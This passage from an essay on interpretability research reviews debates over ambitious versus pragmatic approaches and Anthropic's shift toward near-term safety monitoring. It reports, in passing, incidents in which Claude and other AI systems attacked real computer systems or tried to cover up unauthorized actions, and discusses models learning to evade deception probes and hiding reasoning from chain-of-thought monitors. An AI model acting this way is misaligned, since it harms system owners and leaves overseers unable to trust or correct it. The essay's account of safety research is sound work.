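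Ngo objected to the new approach for much the same reason as he had to Segerie's argument two years earlier. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their work would change the world, or would have done that work if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers were now worried about.

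*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different criticism. It argues that researchers could end up with the worst of both approaches, doing the extra work of studying a model's internals, losing to simpler methods on practical tasks, and having no freedom to pursue understanding for its own sake. DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first deals with part of this, since a researcher who finds that a prompt works can stop there. The rule doesn't help with research that needs five years to beat simpler methods, because a field that followed it strictly would drop that research early.

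### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's sparse autoencoder, defended complete explanation as a goal four days after DeepMind's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his own opinion and not OpenAI's, he compares partial methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues and may mislead the programmer. With a debugger, which shows the whole state of the program, the programmer often finds that several assumptions were false.

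Gao also expects that very advanced AI will differ from today's models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working.

His main evidence of progress is a method for training models with very few connections. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. In models trained this way, Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over the model's whole training text instead of over similar sentences.

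The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because Gao's team built models to be easy to understand, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing model. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models. He hopes first for a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, from which researchers would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress, though a critic could take it as a sign of how far away the goal is.

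One commenter doubted that "full understanding" of a model was achievable, because a model contains more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Even a reliable answer to one question would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes it. He saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to give better answers than other methods do. He still wanted most of the research to continue.

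Another commenter gave what may be the best safety argument for ambitious work. Training a model against a deception probe may teach it to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect, which is also the risk with Goodfire's hallucination probes. Developers who understood what was causing the deception could correct it directly, and an explanation of the cause might also be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thought existing methods might produce such explanations with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of help from AI.

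In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's post *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave ambitious researchers some encouragement. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret when the network's design is improved in ordinary ways, with its size and training data unchanged. He concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training another network to untangle them. Other researchers dispute how far this applies to large language models. If he is right, complete explanation is more realistic than DeepMind's team believed, but many of the newcomers who worked on sparse autoencoders were solving a problem that barely existed.

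### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote the goal of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was no longer the interpretability team's main focus. The goal had proved difficult, and the team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour.

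Part of the reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its surroundings had influenced it.

The other reason is that the method Segerie had preferred, checking a model's written reasoning, will miss more of what models are doing as they solve more problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

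Segerie was right that complete explanation was too far away to rely on, and two of the teams that pursued it hardest no longer put it first. But he expected models' written reasoning to make access to their internals mostly unnecessary, and that looks much less safe to assume in 2026 than it did in 2023. Defenders of interpretability were right that internal access is needed, though much of the work they defended aimed at complete explanation.

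None of this shows how many people the field should have had. Probes and steering vectors were simple enough that a much smaller community could have developed them. Lindsey's team had only five people in late 2025, and its most useful work depended on access to models that outsiders could not examine. But Anthropic's fellows helped develop natural language autoencoders, a method for turning activations into text, so at least some people from the training programs contributed to the kind of monitoring that now seems most urgent.
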